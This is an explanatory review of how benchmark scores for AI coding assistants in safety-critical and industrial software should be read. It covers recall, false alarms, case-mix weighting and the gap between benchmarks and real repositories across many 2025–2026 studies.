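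All 45 real bugs in the test were null-pointer bugs. The test also had 67 warnings about buffer overflows and about memory used after the program had released it, all of them false. LLM4PFA removed 86% of the overflow warnings and 96% of the memory warnings, but a tool that discarded every warning would have scored 100% on both. The 96% is the upper end of the paper's claim to remove "72% to 96%" of false alarms. For null-pointer warnings, the figure was 72%, and only 36% of the warnings that LLM4PFA kept were real.

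Recall can rise when a tool works badly. A simpler version of LLM4PFA gave the solver all the conditions at once. The solver often failed, and each failure left the warning in place. On a subset of the warnings, this version had a recall of 94% and removed 30% of the false alarms, while the full version had a recall of 91% and removed 71%.

LLM4PFA is also the hybrid method that Tencent tested on its advertising software. The headline from Du and colleagues at Tencent is that it removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms with high recall. The real bugs it discarded are easier to see as counts:

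| Model | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept | Real bugs lost, of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 94% | 88% | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 95% | 86% | 15 |
| Qwen3-Coder (2025) | 98% | 79% | 22 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 98% | 75% | 26 |

The best figures for false alarms and recall come from different models. Using GPT-4o instead of Claude Opus 4 would spare reviewers about 13 false alarms, or two to four hours of work by Tencent's estimate, but would miss 13 more real bugs. That would save ten to 20 minutes for each additional bug missed, a tradeoff few companies would want.

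None of the four models reached the 90% recall that Tencent expects. Du and colleagues conclude that LLM4PFA could replace at least one round of manual review, but that some manual review is still necessary. The effect depends on which round it replaces. At present, a second reviewer rechecks every warning that the first has dismissed. If LLM4PFA replaced only the first round, a person would still see the 13 bugs that it discarded with Claude Opus 4. If it replaced the second, developers could no longer count on anyone to correct their mistaken dismissals.

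Recall fell from 93% on open-source code to 75% at Tencent, even though GPT-4o is a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The kinds of bug don't obviously explain it, because null-pointer warnings gave the models the most trouble at Tencent. Tencent's cases may also have been fairly easy. Its analyser works quickly, without compiling the code, so most of its warnings concern short fragments. Du and colleagues say this partly explains the good results, and that the method does worse when a bug depends on several functions.

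### Averages over unlike problems

A benchmark that covers many industries does not depend on one company's code, but its average depends on how the researchers weight the parts. In *IndustryCode*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 125 problems from practitioners' production code and divided them into 579 sub-problems. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), solved 68.1% of the sub-problems and 42.5% of the full problems on the first attempt. These figures are success rates, not recall.

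Here the selection probably lowered the scores. The researchers rewrote the problems to stop models from reproducing code seen in training, and made them harder by adding more demanding mathematics and more error handling. A model might do better on the original work than on the benchmark.

The 42.5% is the unweighted average of the scores for four programming languages. The published percentages imply that 63 of the 106 test problems are in Python, 25 in C++, 16 in MATLAB and two in Stata, a statistics package. The two Stata problems together therefore affect the average as much as the 63 Python problems.

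This can make small differences look large. GPT-5.2 (2025) solved 30 full problems and GPT-5.1 (2025) solved 28, but their scores were 32.4% and 18.9%. One of the two extra problems was in Stata, and it alone was worth 12.5 points. If every problem counts equally, the scores are 28% and 26%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro (2025) share first place with 42 problems each, or 40%.

Neither way of averaging gives makers of critical software the information they need. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, would learn very little from the overall score, because only two of the benchmark's problems are in aerospace engineering, while 14 are in finance and business.

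### Matching a recording

A program can match its reference set perfectly and still be wrong. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude (version not stated) recordings of a controller's inputs and outputs and had it write a program to behave the same way. Plants could use such a method to replace old controllers whose source code has been lost. In the main test, published in November 2026, Claude worked on 47 programs that other people had written. Each recording covered 4,000 control cycles (just under seven minutes), and Claude could check its program against the recording up to three times.

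| Inputs used for the comparison | Programs with an exact match | Average share of cycles that matched |
|---|---|---|
| The recording that Claude worked from | 43 of 47 | 96.5% |
| New random inputs of the same kind | 25 of 45 | 94.1% |
| Inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour | 12 of 47 | 83.2% |

The programs went wrong mostly in situations that the recordings didn't contain. In a trial run with three simpler controllers, separate from the 47, one recording showed that a timer ran for at least a certain time, but the exact duration couldn't be determined from it. Claude set the timer to 1 second, and the correct value was 1.5. Its program reproduced the whole recording but matched the original on only 70% of cycles with new inputs. On a real machine, a timer like this might determine how long a guard stays locked after a blade stops.

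Much of this doesn't show in the averages. With random inputs, 21 of the 47 programs had at least one output that never changed, so any program that never changed that output would match it. One pulse generator matched the recording perfectly but matched only 13% of cycles with the more demanding inputs. A conventional learning method, with no language model, matched 97% of the recorded cycles and 40% of the new ones. A near-perfect match with the recording is therefore weak evidence that a program is correct.

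For 31 programs with errors, Chang and Khan gave fresh copies of Claude better evidence, a second recording that included rare behaviour. Average agreement on further inputs that Claude hadn't seen rose from 80% to 98%, and exact matches rose from one to 20. They also ruled out a common worry about public benchmarks, that the model might remember the answers. When they altered the behaviour of ten programs but kept the original names, Claude's versions followed the altered behaviour.

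Some of the programs came with written rules, mostly about safety, that a recording may never test. The originals satisfied 273 of the 275 rules. Claude's first versions satisfied 250, and the versions it wrote with the extra recordings satisfied 271.

### Turning requirements into proofs

A model checker can test a program against written requirements without any recording. It searches systematically through the program's possible behaviour, usually up to some limit, for a violation of a stated property. Engineers normally have to translate each requirement into such a property by hand. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecVerify, a system that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to do this translation.

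The evaluation covers nine of the ten aerospace control problems in a public set from Lockheed Martin. The researchers excluded the tenth, an autopilot, because they could not convert it to C. The nine problems have 58 requirements in total. The programs are short, 41 to 251 lines each, and were generated automatically, so they may be tidier than code that people write.

Claude's properties were logically equivalent to the hand-written ones for 46 of the 58 requirements, or 79%. The experts' notation could not express another four requirements, so those could not be compared. Claude matched 85% of the remaining 54.

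SpecVerify finished verifying only 27 requirements, or 46.5%, the same number as CoCoSim, a NASA tool that relies on hand-written properties. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the unfinished cases to the model checker running out of time, not to Claude's translations. Thirteen of the 27 come from a single problem that they label as training cases. Without that problem, each tool completed 14 of 45, or 31%.

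The experts' reference set also contained mistakes. One property had an input connected to a constant zero, so the check would have ignored some dangerous values. SpecVerify also exposed a defect that CoCoSim missed, in a function that picks the middle of three sensor readings. If one reading is enormous, rounding errors wipe out the other two and the function picks the wrong one. CoCoSim calculates with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors, but a flight computer rounds its results. An assistant compared with a faulty reference set can therefore lose marks for correct answers.

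Claude also misunderstood two requirements. One concerned a system that compares three redundant signals, and the document described the comparison poorly. Such misreadings are dangerous because if the program satisfies the misread property, the model checker's proof succeeds and gives no sign of the mistake.

### Running the code in a simulated plant

In a test reported in *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a verification system called Agents4PLC used GPT-5.5 (2026) to write a program for handing over a workpiece, along with the properties for checking it. The program was supposed to release the workpiece so that a receiver could take it and confirm receipt. GPT-5.5 misinterpreted the receiver's sensor and made the program wait for confirmation before releasing the workpiece. The properties contained the same mistake, so the program passed every check. In the simulated plant, the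 gripper and the receiver waited for each other indefinitely.

PLCWorld, from October 2026, catches such errors by running each program with a model of the machine it controls. In every cycle, the program reads the simulated sensors and sets its outputs, and the simulated machine moves accordingly. For example, a program might close a gripper, wait for a fixed time and then lift. If the gripper closes too slowly, the lift goes up empty, even though the commands look correct in the code. Koziolek and colleagues did not report a test of this kind for Spec2Control.

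Kim and colleagues wrote 100 tasks based on control relationships in 2,201 industrial files, then varied the starting conditions to make 473 cases. They checked the benchmark unusually carefully. Four practitioners reviewed the tasks, which led to changes in 18. Correct reference programs passed all 473 cases, and each of 542 deliberately faulty programs triggered the rule it was meant to break.

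GPT-5.5, writing each program in one attempt and without tools, completed the task in about 63% of cases. Kim and colleagues recorded violations of safety rules separately, because a program can complete a task unsafely. They also tested a simple preliminary check of whether programs had the right format, inputs and outputs. Of the cases whose programs passed, 37% still ended in an incomplete task or a safety violation. This check is much weaker than compiling or formally verifying the code, so the 37% doesn't measure how many errors would survive serious verification.

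Four systems that add such steps performed no better overall. When these systems used GPT-5.5, between 41% and 49% of the cases that passed the simple check went wrong, against 39% for GPT-5.5 alone in a matched comparison. Kim and colleagues had to adapt the systems to PLCWorld and limit how much computing they used, so the systems' developers might get better results. Still, extra checks don't guarantee a working machine if they rest on the same misunderstanding as the code.

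These results are compatible with Spec2Control's 98.6%, because PLCWorld's machines grip, lift and carry objects, while Spec2Control mostly regulates continuous flows with tested blocks. Nobody has compared PLCWorld's simulated machines with measurements from real ones, and it detects only violations of the safety rules it includes. But what it measures is much closer to what a plant operator needs to know than a match with a reference diagram is.

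The 63% also depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard cases. GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs compete for the same equipment. The hard cases made up 36% of the benchmark and nearly three quarters of the failures.

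## How scores change as tasks become harder

PLCWorld's hard cases differ from its easy ones in several ways at once, so GPT-5.5's low score on them doesn't show what made them hard. Some other experiments change only one thing about the task and keep the model and the scoring the same.

### Three edits to the same robot code

AKE Technologies, which builds production systems, programs its robot arms in RAPID, an ABB language that rarely appears in public code. A simple routine moves an arm from one position to another, and each instruction names the target position, the speed and the tool. AKE's developers often adapt old routines to new production lines. In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares and Herbold (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B (2024) make three kinds of edit to 1,720 of these routines. The easiest was changing one argument, such as the speed, throughout a routine.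 The next was inserting an instruction that moves the arm to a point offset from one of its positions. The hardest was reversing the routine so the arm travels back.

The prompts contained AKE's coding rules and a few examples. The model made ten attempts at each edit, and a program checked every attempt against the rules. These are the results with English prompts:

| Edit | At least one of ten attempts correct | All ten attempts correct | Routines with no correct attempt |
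|---|---|---|---|
| Change an argument | 99.4% | 74.1% | 11 |
| Add an offset | 92.0% | 39.9% | 138 |
| Reverse the routine | 83.7% | 52.9% | 280 |

Fares and Herbold call the first column accuracy. It is a success rate, not recall, and a lenient one, because it requires only one correct attempt in ten. That is reasonable if the company also runs the checking program, which can discard the wrong attempts. A developer without the program would see one attempt and have to judge it by eye. For offsets, all ten attempts were correct on 39.9% of the routines, and between one and nine were correct on another 52.1%, so a single attempt succeeds between 45% and 87% of the time.

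The hardest edit also differs between the two middle columns. Reversing had the most complete failures, but adding an offset was the least consistent. Most of the complete failures in reversing involved the arm's home position. AKE's rules require an extra instruction when the arm leaves home and forbid it when the arm returns, and on some routines the model got this wrong in all ten attempts. Retrying fixes scattered errors but doesn't help much when the model consistently misapplies a rule.

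German prompts barely affected scores on argument changes, the easiest edit (99.7%), or on offsets (91.9%), but the score on reversing fell to 77.3%. The share of routines with ten correct attempts roughly halved for both harder edits, to 19.0% for offsets and 27.7% for reversing. Testing only argument changes would have made the language of the prompt seem not to matter.

Even the hardest of these edits is fairly easy. Fares and Herbold used only the simplest kind of routine, with two positions and few special cases, and left out 3,293 complex ones. The checking program compared the code with AKE's rules, but no robot or simulator ran the code.

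### Same model, different case mix

The three accuracy figures can produce very different averages. Suppose that 70% of a company's edits are argument changes, 20% are offsets and 10% are reversals. (These weights, and the ones below, are invented for illustration.) The average accuracy is

0.7 × 99.36 + 0.2 × 91.97 + 0.1 × 83.72 = 96.3%.

At a second company, 20% of the edits are argument changes, 30% are offsets and 50% are reversals. Its average is

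0.2 × 99.36 + 0.3 × 91.97 + 0.5 × 83.72 = 89.3%.

The same model's failure rate nearly triples, from 3.7% to 10.7%. Reversals cause 44% of the failures at the first company and 76% at the second.

A vendor can therefore raise a score by adding easy cases to the test, and a better model can score lower than its predecessor if it is tested on a harder mix. Buyers who have the score at each difficulty level can correct for this by weighting the scores to match the mix of tasks in their own project, but they can't do so from the overall 96.3% alone.

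Reweighting also can't produce results for tasks the benchmark left out. Spec2Control's test included no plant start-up sequences, so no reweighting of its 98.6% would give a score for them.

### Several flaws in one file

Tasks can also become harder because there is more to find. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, took source files from GitHub and had a language model rewrite them to contain one, three, five or nine security flaws, with 1,000 files at each level. The files were all of similar length, 7,500 to 10,000 tokens. Five models then received a list of 25 types of flaw and an instruction to name every type present. For C code, Qwen2.5-72B (2024) scored as follows:

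| Flaws in the file | Recall | Average number found | Files with a complete and correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 0.9 | 91% |
| 3 | 55% | 1.6 | 23% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 8% |
| 9 | 39% | 3.5 | 5% |

The model found more flaws when the code contained more, but not enough to keep up with the increase. If it had found each of five flaws independently with a probability of 91%, 62% of its lists would have been complete, but only 8% were. The other four models followed the same pattern in C. Llama 3.3 70B (2024) did best of these four when there were nine flaws, finding 46% of them.

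Pushkar and colleagues attribute this to count bias, a tendency to give too few answers when a question has many. A short list from the assistant is therefore poor evidence that a file has few flaws. Fixing the reported flaws and running the assistant again might help, as might asking about one type of flaw at a time, but the study tested neither.

The size of the drop is less certain than the table suggests. The reference set is the list of flaws that the rewriting model was told to insert, and the paper describes no check that it inserted them all. If it skipped some when the list was long, the assistants were penalized for not finding flaws that weren't in the code. The reported precision is also close to 100% at nearly every level, which is hard to believe of 2024 models working on GitHub files that nobody had checked for existing flaws.

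The Python results also don't fit well with the explanation that models stop reporting flaws after finding a few, because recall fell between one flaw and three, then rose at five and again at nine. Llama 3.3 70B's recall fell from 51% to 40%, then rose to 59%. Three other models showed the same pattern. The fifth model's Python results are identical to its C results, presumably because of a copying error.

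### A simple algorithm and a harder one

A small study, *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026), found some evidence that generated code gets worse as the algorithm gets harder. In December 2025, Öztop asked six chat assistants for C code that followed MISRA C, a set of coding rules that makers of critical embedded software use to avoid risky constructs. He made the request three times per assistant for each of two algorithms, CRC16 and COBS. CRC16 computes a checksum by shifting bits. COBS re-encodes data so that a zero byte can mark the end of a packet, which takes pointers and careful checks on buffer sizes.

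A static analyser found 23 rule violations in the 18 CRC16 programs and 132 in the 18 COBS programs. Individual assistants averaged between 0.3 and 2.3 violations per program on CRC16, and between 1.0 and about 15 on COBS. Sixteen of the CRC16 programs worked at the first attempt, compared with 12 of the COBS programs. This difference in first-attempt success could easily be due to chance.

The sixfold rise in violations overstates the danger. About half of the 132 violations were of a single advisory rule, that a function should have only one exit. COBS programs are also longer, and two assistants made theirs even longer by adding an unrequested decoder. However, three violations, all in those decoders, involved pointer arithmetic that could reach an invalid address.

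How well a program followed the rules did not predict whether it worked. Claude averaged the fewest violations on COBS (1.0 per program), but only one of its three programs worked. All three of ChatGPT's programs worked, despite an average of 5.3 violations. Three runs are too few to rank the assistants, and the report gives inconsistent version numbers for some assistants.

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, counted between 13 and 67 violations of the related MISRA C++ rules in the checksum code from each of five assistants. These counts aren't comparable with Öztop's much lower ones for CRC16, because Umer included the code that tests the algorithm and Öztop excluded it. That test code contained at least 16 of ChatGPT's 18 violations. Umer also set only one task, so the study can't show how violations change as tasks become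 harder.

### Which kinds of complexity predict failure

If some measure of complexity predicted failure well, developers could compute it in advance and check the riskiest answers more carefully. The usual candidates are length, nesting depth (how many loops and conditions sit inside one another) and cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a function).

Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, had two older models predict what 300 Python functions would return. They sorted the functions into three bands by cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (2024) did better than the other model in every band:

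| Complexity | Correct | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 101 of 108 | 94% | 87% to 97% |
| Medium | 96 of 120 | 80% | 72% to 87% |
| High | 38 of 72 | 53% | 41% to 65% |
| All | 235 of 300 | 78% | 73% to 83% |

The overall score of 78% matches only the middle band. Complexity had a moderate negative correlation with correct answers (−0.33 to −0.43), and no complexity measure clearly predicted correctness better than the others. Factors other than complexity probably explain some of the drop. All the high-complexity functions came from LeetCode and BigCodeBench-Hard. The model did worse on BigCodeBench-Hard (47%) than on LeetCode (65%), even though BigCodeBench-Hard had a smaller share of its functions in the high band.

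In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship in a much larger test. They computed about 300 properties of Python programs and trained a classifier to predict from them whether a model would correctly judge a program's output. Given one case where the model succeeded and one where it failed, the classifier identified which was which about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictive power came largely from length. A neural network trained on the raw code reached 86%, but it doesn't explain its predictions, and each new language model would need its own network. Mächtle and colleagues caution against relying heavily on such predictors in safety-critical work.

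*Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Molzam Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) and GPT-4o (2024), on 865 programming tasks from four benchmarks. All six models failed the same 114 tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, 35 tasks went unsolved by every model, compared with about two expected if the models' failures had been independent. Yet complexity measures explained at most 32% of the variation in failure rates on LiveCodeBench and had no statistically significant relationship with failure on the other three benchmarks.

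Molzam Sharifloo and colleagues read the failed programs and found four recurring problems: the models wrote incomplete algorithms, overlooked unusual inputs, returned answers in the wrong format, or mistook a task for a more familiar one. One task asked whether a string of brackets contained a nested pair, but all six models treated it as the textbook problem of checking that brackets balance, a mistake that counting branches would not have predicted.

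Some of the 114 tasks were bad tests because their instructions were vague and the hidden checks accepted only one reading of them. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the generally weaker Llama 3.3 70B failed fewer tasks than any other model, partly because it took instructions literally. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two reserved network addresses, as a programmer normally would, and failed because the test expected them.

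Scores on formal specification tasks also tend to fall as programs become more complex. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026), success fell as programs gained branches, deeper loops and more variables. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) also reports more failures on functions with many branches, but the models had little trouble with some of those functions.

The number of interacting parts may be a better guide to difficulty than the size of a change. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SecPRBench, a benchmark of 265 past changes to software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all of the changes introduced a security flaw that people found later. An agent must explain the flaw, not just name the right file, to get credit. Across eight agents, recall was 69.6% for flaws that a reader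 could understand from one file and 38.5% for flaws that involved five or more. The gap remained among changes of similar size, and size itself was only weakly related to recall. These results are observational, and many of the flaws that spanned five or more files came from one project, the V8 JavaScript engine.

Timing matters a great deal in control software, but it is where there is the least evidence. SecPRBench has only ten flaws in which the outcome depends on the order of simultaneous operations. None of the eight agents found more than six of them, and one found none. A more elaborate review system using Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) found all ten, so current models can find these flaws. But ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, and all of them are in ordinary software, where a late answer is usually harmless, whereas a brake controller fails if a correct answer arrives too late.

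### Whether newer models have flattened the slope

Nobody appears to have repeated the RAPID or multiple-flaw experiments with 2026 models. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (Fares, 2026), a plan for further research, restates the RAPID results but adds none for newer models.

SecPRBench is the best substitute, because it compares older and newer models on the same changes. A flaw counts as easy for an agent if at least six of the other seven agents found it, and as contested if only one to three did. Seven of the eight agents found at least 90% of their easy flaws. The top four agents on contested flaws were Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 (all 2026), which found 48% to 57% of them. Three others, including GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), found 10% to 19%, and the weakest found 5%.

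GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol used the same tools and settings, so their scores can be compared directly. Overall recall rose from 56% to 76%. The newer model found 58 flaws that the older one missed, and missed only four that the older one found. Both models found more than 90% of the easy flaws, so much of the improvement came on harder ones. On these tasks, recall falls less steeply with difficulty for GPT-6 Sol than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

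Recall still falls steeply among the harder flaws. All eight agents missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their misses were independent. Some of the 23 may reflect errors in the reference set or the scoring. Defining difficulty by which flaws other models find also guarantees some decline, because it sorts the flaws by how models performed.

Two other studies avoid that problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that review agents improved steadily over six months of 2026, but that bugs that require reasoning about distant parts of the code remained harder to catch. Its best agent, using Claude Opus 5 (2026), caught 80% of the bugs that people had found before merging the code and 64% of those they found only afterwards. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), an experienced compiler developer reviewed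 the repairs that had passed every test, and only GPT-5 (2025) could fix any of the hardest bugs.

Each new generation of models most likely makes easy the tasks that were hard for the previous one, but scores still fall as tasks get harder beyond that point. A benchmark on which every good model scores above 90% is therefore little help in choosing a model or predicting how any of them will do on the hardest part of a project.

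### Asking for results at each level

Readers should ask for the number of cases at each level, the number correct and a confidence interval. The DeepSeek-Coder-V2 table above comes close to this. If the cases come in clusters, such as several flaws in one file, the report should also give the number of clusters. It should state how many attempts the model had and whether they were filtered, because RAPID reversals score 83.7% or 52.9% depending on that choice.

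The levels must be based on something users can measure in their own code before running the assistant, such as the number of files or branches involved. SecPRBench's easy and contested groups are useful for comparing models, but a developer can't sort new code into them without running the other seven agents and already knowing where the flaws are. With measurable levels, a company can classify a random sample of its own tasks and use each level's share as its weight. It should keep the same weights if it later compares two versions of an assistant, as Yang and colleagues do when comparing recall on flaws that developers fixed at different times. Otherwise, a change in the kinds of flaw could look like a change in the models.

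If the company doesn't know its case mix, the lowest score is the safe choice, because no weighted average can fall below it. For the three RAPID edits, the lowest score is 83.7% with ten attempts and a checking program. This lower bound applies only to those three edits on simple routines.

The lowest score can also be low by chance. Suppose a benchmark has ten difficulty levels with 20 cases each, and the true recall is 90% at every level. The chance that at least one level scores 80% or less is about three in four. Evaluators should therefore choose a few broad levels before the test and not search for a bad one afterwards.

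Few benchmarks have enough hard cases to support strong claims about recall on hard tasks. A perfect score on 20 hard cases shows, with 95% confidence, only that recall on such cases is at least 86%. Showing 99% recall with the same confidence would take a perfect score on 299 independent cases. PLCWorld has about 170 hard cases, and many of them are variations on the same task.

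## Tests on real codebases and known defects

Most of the tests so far gave the assistant a function, a file or a written task that researchers had prepared. A developer's repository is far larger, and nobody has marked the relevant part. Several studies from 2026 test assistants on real repositories, usually by checking whether an assistant would have caught defects that developers have already found and fixed.

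### What a whole repository changes

Real codebases contain more code than benchmarks do. In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) count 15,232 functions in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Their security tool discards the functions that outside input can't reach, which leaves 390. A language model then narrows these to 49 before the search for flaws begins. This saves a lot of money, but the tool can't find a flaw in a function it has discarded.

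Defects also become rare, so precision can collapse through the base rate alone.

The evidence for a defect may be spread across several parts of the code. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 known security flaws in C and C++ projects. For 59.7% of them, explaining the flaw required code outside the functions and definitions that the fix changed.

Some requirements exist only as programmers' habits. In the multimedia project gpac, programmers often use a function's result without checking for a null pointer, because the function never returns one when called as the project intends. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the conventional analyser CodeQL on gpac and got 6,345 warnings, 4,827 of them caused by this habit. A programmer new to the project might object to the same lines.

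### Defects that got past review

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, asked whether assistants that review code changes would have caught defects that later caused trouble. They started from SWE-bench, a public collection of 2,294 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, each with its eventual fix. From each fix they worked backwards to the change that had introduced the defect:

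1. Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) read the problem and the fix, and decided whether more careful review of an earlier change might have prevented it. The researchers dropped the rest, such as requests for new features.
2. The command git blame, which shows which change last touched each line, traced the lines that the fix had altered.
3. The researchers kept a case only if those lines led back to exactly one pull request, which is a proposed change that reviewers discuss before it goes in.

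This left 584 cases. The evaluation used 174 of them, all from a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench. Django, a web framework, supplies 63 of the 174.

The instructions for the first filtering step treat a defect as preventable if fixing it corrected almost any incorrect behaviour, so a defect can pass even if a reviewer could not have seen it in the change. The last change to a line also isn't always the one that broke it. Both problems would make the assistants look worse than they are.

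Four models reviewed each change in two ways. In the first, a single pass, the model saw the title, the description and the changed lines, and listed possible bugs. In the second, called Reflexion, the model then received its own review with an instruction to find what it had missed. The models could not run code or open other files in either version. The researchers also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial Google product whose underlying model is undisclosed. Three other models judged whether any comment described the known defect, and whether each comment was useful. The table gives the average of the three judges' results.

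| System | Known defects found | Comments judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (2025), Reflexion | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025), Reflexion | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 23.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026), Reflexion | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (2025), Reflexion | 13.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist (2026) | 8.1% | 78.0% |

The first column is recall. With 174 cases, the interval around the top scores runs from roughly 26% to 40%.

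The study's design suggests some reasons why the best systems found only about a third of the defects, though the study doesn't isolate the cause. Every defect in the set went into the project despite discussion averaging 36 comments per pull request, so the test excludes mistakes that reviewers caught at the time. The models also saw only the changed lines and had no way to test a suspected defect.

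In one of the Django cases, code for deleting a database index looked up any index on the given columns. If a uniqueness rule covered the same columns, the lookup returned two results and the operation crashed. The bug is easy to see once a user has reported the crash, but to catch it earlier, a reviewer would have had to think of that combination unprompted.

### Useful comments and missed defects

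Gemini Code Assist found about 14 of the 174 defects, yet the judges called 78% of its comments useful. These figures are compatible because usefulness is measured as a share of comments, and a comment counts as useful if it makes any valid point, including one about style or speed. A tool that made a single sensible remark about style on every change would score 100% for usefulness without finding any of the defects.

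The usefulness score also depends heavily on the judge and the wording of the instructions. The researchers told the judges to dismiss a comment only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. One judge called 98% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, and another called 58% useful. The researchers also had the judges rate GPT-5.2's single-pass comments under three differently worded instructions. For these same comments, usefulness ranged from 15% to 99% across judges and wordings, while recall ranged only from 22% to 31%.

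People find this kind of judging hard too. Three experienced developers labelled 60 comments from GPT-5.2, and they agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments, depending on which two developers were compared.

A company that picks a review tool because developers like its comments learns very little about what the tool misses. Acceptance rates in deployed products have the same limitation.

### Recall by root cause and severity

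In the first version of *CR-Bench*, from March 2026, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues compared recall across kinds of defect. They report that all four agents they tested did fairly well on logic faults and on faults in how components fit together, but none found a memory defect. They find this plausible because memory defects generally show up in a running system.

The November version suggests a more mundane explanation, because it lists only one memory defect among the 174. It also lists three data-handling defects and none whose root cause is concurrency, so the benchmark provides no evidence about timing faults.

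The result for severity is based on more cases. In March, all four agents found high-severity defects more often than lesser ones. In November, GPT-5.2 with Reflexion found 46% of the 56 high-severity defects and 27% of the 105 medium ones, and GPT-5-mini found 49% and 26%. The two smaller models showed no clear difference. It is encouraging that the better models did best on severe defects, but they still missed more than half of them. Claude Opus 4.5 judged severity, and "high" means that a defect broke core functions of a Python package. The rating does not measure the risk of injury.

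The two versions disagree on whether Reflexion makes comments worse. In the March version, it cut the useful share of GPT-5.2's comments from 84% to 66%. In the November version, with the same judge model, it raised that share from 82% to 90%. Recall rose by about six points in both, so the recall gain is the safer finding.

### High recall on the benchmark, false alarms on live code

Li and colleagues ran the same tools on known flaws and on live projects, which few studies do. Their benchmark has 265 known security flaws of eight types from C, C++ and Java projects. For the live projects, they used recent versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, including several pieces of the Linux kernel. Nobody knows which flaws the live code contains, so the researchers counted the warnings and estimated how many were false.

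| | Codex with GPT-5.4 (2026) | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws found | 165 of 265 (62%) | 192 of 265 (72%) |
| Benchmark warnings that matched a known flaw | 46% | 31% |
| Warnings on live projects | 44 | 131 |
| Live warnings judged false | 9 (20%) | 103 (79%) |
| Live warnings judged real | 35 | 28 |

Claude Code had higher recall than Codex on the benchmark. On live code, it raised three times as many warnings as Codex, but 28 of them were real, compared with 35 of Codex's. The number of flaws in those projects is unknown, but it is the same for both tools. If each real warning concerns a different flaw, Codex therefore had the higher recall on live code, the reverse of the benchmark ranking. The difference is small, though, and each tool ran only once.

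Codex judged the warnings, including its own. People checked 621 of the 6,442 labels and agreed with 94% of them. They sampled up to five real and five false warnings per tool and repository, which should have covered nearly all of Codex's 44 warnings. Favouritism therefore probably doesn't explain a difference as large as 20% versus 79%, but the study gives no separate agreement rate for Codex's own warnings.

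Conventional tools did no better than Claude Code. About 86% of CodeQL's sampled warnings on C and C++ projects were false, as were 77% of those on Java projects.

The language-model tools that researchers had built specifically to find flaws did worst. RepoAudit, running on GPT-5.4, found two of the 110 C and C++ flaws, while Codex found 66 with the same model, so the model a tool runs on is evidently a poor guide to what the tool will find. RepoAudit's original evaluation had included only four known flaws from the Linux kernel, each contained in a single function.

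Many of the misses came from not knowing the project. One Linux memory leak involves nlmsg_new, a kernel function that allocates memory, in a file of more than 17,000 lines. Codex and Claude Code both searched the file for allocation calls and overlooked that name. Li and colleagues then gave the tools a complete list of each project's functions for allocating and releasing memory, and repeated the test on 50 memory leaks:

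| Tool | Recall without the list | Recall with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80% | 96% |
| Codex | 68% | 90% |
| CodeQL | 6% | 56% |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 0% | 48% |

Developers who know their own project could write much of such a list, so this part of the gap between benchmark and repository performance looks fixable. But the list wouldn't help with every miss. In an image-processing library, Claude Code accepted a function as safe because it released its memory at the end, missing that the function could return earlier.

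### Flawed and repaired versions of the same code

A paired test can show whether an assistant recognises a defect or merely reacts to code that looks dangerous, which recall doesn't show. The test presents the same code from before and after a repair, each version separately. The versions often differ by only a line or two, so an assistant that recognises the defect should flag only the first.

Rajan (2026), in *MultiVer*, describes a system that examines Python code from four angles (security, correctness, performance and style), with Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) doing most of the analysis. It raises an alarm if either the security or the correctness check objects. Rajan tested it on 100 flawed samples and 102 repaired ones:

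| Setting | Flawed samples flagged | Repaired samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Main system | 82.7% | 85.0% |
| Without retrieved examples | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Weighted vote of the four checks | 37.7% | 35.3% |

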